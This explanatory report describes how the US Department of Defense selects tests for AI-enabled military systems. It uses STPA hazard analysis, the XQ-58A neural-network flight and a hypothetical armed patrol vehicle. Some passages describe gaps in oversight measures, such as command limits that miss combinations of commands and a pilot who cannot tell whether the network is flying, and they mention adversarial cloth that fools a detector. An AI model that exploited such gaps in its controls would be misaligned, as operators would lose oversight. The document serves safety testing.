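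Two programmes with identical patrol vehicles might each need 299 error-free trials. In the first, government testers watched the contractor run 200 trials with the final software in realistic conditions, so the programme needs only 99 more. In the second, the contractor supplied only a summary, so the team has to run all 299. The vehicles have the same level of autonomy, but the second programme needs about three times as much new testing. However, the department does not assign weights to the factors, so a cautious team and a hurried one could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

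The mission-based risk assessment covers what an enemy or a harsh environment could do to a unit that depends on the system. The team identifies the functions essential to the mission, works out which threats could affect them, including threats to the AI itself, and ranks the weaknesses it finds. The department also wants teams to consider threats in combination. Smoke would blind the patrol vehicle's camera, but the supervisor would see the blank picture and send guards. Jamming would cut the radio link, but the vehicle could still detect an intruder and sound its siren. If both happened at once, an intruder could walk past without setting off any warning. A team that tested smoke and jamming separately would miss this. Under DoD's general instruction on operational testing (DoD, 2024), teams update the assessment before purchasing decisions to account for changes in the design, the environment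 and the threats.

Test officials were choosing tests by risk long before the current interest in autonomy. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, 2003) let the armed services take over decisions on testing and fielding a software increment if it posed no more than moderate risk. For information and business systems, DOT&E (2010) tied the amount of testing to the risk and mission impact of each capability. Officials can assess these as easily for an office program as for an armed vehicle, but they might disagree about whether the program has a level of autonomy at all.

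The Department of Defense adds procedures for the AI itself. If a system contains several models, testers have to consider each one as well as their combined results. The test strategy must include model cards, which are short documents on what a model can do and where it fails, and data cards, which describe where its data came from. It also needs a plan for monitoring the system and noticing changes that call for new tests. Testers must define what counts as enough testing, for example by measuring whether the test data contain the combinations of features that occur in real operations. The patrol vehicle's test images might include many foggy scenes and many people in rain capes, but no images of a person wearing a rain cape in fog.

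Combinatorial testing, one of the techniques the department suggests, is a way to look for such gaps. If five conditions can each take four values, there are 1,024 combinations. A common version covers every pair of values instead, which here can take as few as 16 runs. It could still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions take particular values together.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, but the department's general instruction still covers those systems, so they aren't exempt from testing. Their testers have less specific guidance. This gap is awkward because the Air Force has already flown an aircraft with networks trained by reinforcement learning. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, the test office's page on these rules, still listed the manual in March 2026. That suggests the manual remained in force, but it doesn't suggest that officials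 had begun to close the gap.

The test office also has fewer people to do this work, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it in a May 2025 memo to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number. The office must approve the test strategy for each programme on its oversight list before operational testing can start. A smaller staff might therefore take longer over each strategy or examine it less closely. It isn't clear which has happened with AI-enabled systems.

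### Choosing by hazard

DoD builds its mission-based assessment on a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it can identify accidents in which every part works as intended, as well as those caused by broken parts, which are the focus of many older methods. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps, and *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) illustrates them with an uncrewed aircraft that lands itself on a carrier.

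1. **Define the purpose.** The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the carrier aircraft, a loss might be a crash at sea, and a hazard might be staying in the air with too little fuel.
2. **Model the control structure.** The team draws a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. Here a remote operator commands the landing software, which controls the aircraft.
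3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team asks when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. It would be dangerous, for example, for the software to abort a landing when fuel is low.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The team asks why that might happen. The software might estimate the crosswind from the aircraft's sideways drift at altitude, wrongly conclude that the wind is too strong for landing, and abort.

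The remote operator could force the aircraft to land, but he has no reason to. He has heard that the wind at the landing site is fine, and the aircraft sends him no information about crosswind, so he expects a normal landing. After the abort he might request another landing, which the software would also abort while the fuel ran down.

Nothing in this example is broken, so a team that tested the software and the operator separately could easily pass both. For a human on the loop, the guidebook advises checking whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person. That might not help much either, because the software doesn't classify its decision as an anomaly. The analysis points to a more specific test, a landing with low fuel, strong wind at altitude and calm air below.

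### A neural network in flight

In July 2023 the US Air Force flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, under the control of neural networks trained in simulation by deep reinforcement learning. Ryan Bowers, a flight test engineer, and John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied STPA before the flight. The aircraft had already gone through the usual airworthiness and safety assessments, according to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper*.

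The test team already had three layers of protection against faulty behavior by the network. The aircraft's own computer limited the size of each command and switched the network off if the aircraft went beyond set speeds or altitudes. Engineers had trained the network to stay within limits, and a separate backup mechanism made it switch itself off if it exceeded them. A remote pilot could also disable it at any time.

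Bowers and Thomas ran three sessions of four, five and two days, including time for training the participants. They treated the network as a black box that could do anything at any moment, and asked whether the protections could handle it. This let them do the analysis without understanding how the network made decisions, but it also meant the results couldn't show how often the network would do something dangerous.

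Their main findings concerned four parts of the system:

- **Command limits.** The computer checked each command separately, so it would let through a dangerous combination of individually acceptable ones. It also took no account of earlier commands. The network could have rolled the aircraft left and right in ever larger swings without breaking a limit, until the swings became too large.
- **Automatic switch-off.** Engineers couldn't easily change the speeds and altitudes that triggered it. Testers therefore couldn't try it out at a gentler setting, and would have had to fly the aircraft to its real limits to see whether it worked.
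- **The pilot's information.** The pilot could see that the aircraft was in "autonomy mode", but this didn't always mean that the network was flying. He had no direct indication of what the network was doing.
- **The handover manoeuvre.** The aircraft had a scripted manoeuvre that levelled it out before returning control to the pilot. Although its purpose was safety, it created new risks of its own.

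MIT AeroAstro describes the confusion over who was in control as potentially catastrophic. It would also have made a test plan based on levels of autonomy unworkable, because a planner has to know whether a person is flying the aircraft or supervising it to choose between the guidebook's tests. In this case, the pilot himself might not have known.

In its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense reports that the study found 50 further safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Finding so many issues after the mandatory reviews is good evidence that those reviews had left gaps. It is weaker evidence for STPA in particular, because no second team spent the same 11 days using a different method, and any careful second look might have found some of the issues. Bowers and Thomas's slides describe only the main findings, so outsiders can't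 judge how serious the 50 were. Thomas also isn't a neutral judge of the method, as a co-author of its handbook and of Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

Because the design was already fixed, the team also had to deal with some faults by changing procedures, which Bowers and Thomas considered heavy-handed. They recommend doing the analysis during design. Hobbs and colleagues (2022) did roughly this for a neural network that flies an uncrewed wingman in formation. They worked out the safety constraints first, as part of developing separate software that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a boundary.

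Even when a team starts early, the results of STPA depend on who takes part. Bowers and Thomas advise setting aside at least five days and inviting operators, the test team, engineers who know the system and, if possible, STPA experts. The Department of Defense warns that the quality of the results may vary widely with the participants' expertise. It also notes that STPA doesn't directly produce a probability or a severity, so the team still has to decide which of the problems it finds deserve most of its time on the range.

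### Choosing by difficulty or by task

The guidebook's table of 29 methods and 15 challenges is organised around what makes a system hard to test. A planner could start with the challenges that the patrol vehicle presents and look up methods for each:

| Challenge | Example in the patrol vehicle | Some of the methods matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Components whose workings testers can't inspect | The object detector | Tests of the AI model, mixed live and simulated trials |
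| Too many conditions to cover | Fog, mud, darkness and unusual clothing | Simulations that vary the scene automatically, searches for the limits of good performance |
| People and machines working together | The approval screen | Measures of team performance, STPA |
| Weaknesses an enemy could exploit | Patterned cloth that fools the detector | Tests of the AI model, STPA |

This is quicker than a hazard analysis and covers far more than the loop arrangements do. But the Department of Defense lists 15 methods for the problem of covering enough conditions, about half of those in the guidebook, and doesn't rank them. The table can remind a planner of methods they might otherwise forget, but it is less useful to one who can run only three.

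Task-based certification narrows the choice by starting with what the system will do. Testers break a mission into tasks, decide how to measure success at each, and certify the system only for the tasks it has performed well in realistic scenarios. The department compares this to the way people earn qualifications as they train. Testers might first certify the patrol vehicle for driving the paved perimeter road in daylight, then for driving the same road at night, and much later for proposing targets. If it did badly in fog, the base could keep it indoors on foggy nights and still use it the rest of the time.

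A level of autonomy can't support such a gradual release, because the vehicle would have a human on the loop whether it drove in daylight, darkness or fog. But certification takes longer, since someone has to write realistic scenarios and define success for every task. Some of those definitions will be subjective. Two examiners would probably agree on whether the vehicle stayed on the road, but might well disagree on whether it searched a car park thoroughly.

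Certifying each task doesn't show that the vehicle as a whole can be trusted. Engineers can argue that it can in an assurance case, which starts with a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims, and links each one to evidence. The main claim might be that the patrol vehicle's gun fires only at people whom an operator has approved. For that to be true, the gun must stay locked without an approval, each approval must apply to one person only, and the gun must aim at the person the operator saw. The engineers then look for "defeaters", the guidebook's term for challenges to a claim. For example, two people might cross paths just after the operator approves one of them, and the software might follow the wrong one. The evidence for the third claim would then have to include trials in which people cross paths, which tests of the screen alone would not cover.

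An assurance case can make thin evidence look more convincing than it is. If the main claim depends on four smaller ones, and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. Engineers often can't reliably estimate these probabilities. The department acknowledges that overall confidence is hard to assess, and that the cases take a long time to write and maintain.

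Engineers can also reduce later testing by changing the design. In code isolation, they separate safety-critical software from the rest, so that a change to one part can't interfere with the other. If the software that locks the patrol vehicle's gun is separate from the software that draws the supervisor's map, an update to the map needs only limited testing. Without that separation, the team might have to retest the gun lock after every map update, even a cosmetic one.

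America's allies also tie testing to a system's use. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for testing and assurance within well-defined use cases throughout a system's life, which is closer to certifying tasks than to ranking systems. The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 policy on dependable AI, directs teams on how to apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI across a system's life. Both leave the detailed test plan to the test team.

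### The patrol vehicle's tests, planned again

The earlier plan for the patrol vehicle came from the guidebook's tests for each loop arrangement. It covered the approval screen, the alerts to the supervisor and the accuracy of the object detector. A hazard analysis would keep all of these tests, because a badly chosen target, a late alert or a missed intruder could each lead to a loss. It would also examine every command in the system.

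For example, it could be dangerous for the operator to withhold approval to fire when an attacker is about to shoot someone, or to approve firing at a maintenance worker. A correct approval could also be dangerous if it arrived late. During a two-second radio delay, a guard walking at 1.5 metres per second would move three metres and could step into the line of fire. Finally, an approval could last too long, leaving the gun free to fire after the attacker has dropped his weapon.

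The same questions about other commands, along with the faults that Bowers and Thomas found in their aircraft, suggest several more tests:

| What could go wrong | Test | Why the earlier plan left it out |
|---|---|---|
| A correct approval arrives too late | Delay the radio signal while a guard crosses in front of a dummy target | It checked the operator's choice but not what happened afterwards |
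| The supervisor halts the vehicle just as the operator approves a shot | Send both commands at the same moment, with the gun unloaded | It tested driving and firing separately |
| Speed and steering are each within limits, but together they tip the vehicle over | Make the sharpest permitted turn at the highest permitted speed on a slope, first in simulation | It concentrated on alerts and the supervisor's reactions |
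| The vehicle stops when it loses the radio link, and blocks the main gate | Cut the link at the gate while an ambulance waits | It had no test of whether stopping was safe |
| The screen shows that the software is driving after it has handed back control | Freeze the display during a handover and ask the supervisor who is driving | It assumed that he would know |

Most of these tests would cost little. Some might need only a few runs, because they check for design mistakes that will appear whenever the conditions are right. If one delayed approval lets the gun fire at a guard, the engineers know they need to make approvals expire sooner without running 299 trials. But operators vary, so when the team tests how often they approve the wrong person, it still has to decide how many trials to run using the statistics and an estimate of the harm, which the hazard analysis doesn't provide.

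Most of the effort goes into the analysis itself. If the operator, the supervisor and the software can give 12 different commands between them, there are 48 questions to answer before anyone looks for causes. At half an hour per question, a team of eight would spend 24 hours in meetings, or 192 hours of work in total. A planner could fill in the form with the loop arrangements in a few minutes, even before engineers had decided how the radio worked, so the form is still useful for early bookings.

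The team also can't do the analysis without knowing who decides, because the diagram in the second step has to show who may give each command and who may cancel it. A level of autonomy supplies only part of this information. "Human in the loop" means that an operator must approve each shot, but it doesn't specify how long her approval lasts or whether the supervisor can withdraw it.

The diagram shows the team how the test plan changes if engineers remove the approval button. The command to approve disappears, along with the tests of late and lasting approvals. The supervisor's command to stop the gun becomes the last check, so a two-second delay now matters because the command might arrive after the shot. The tests of the slope and the main gate stay the same.
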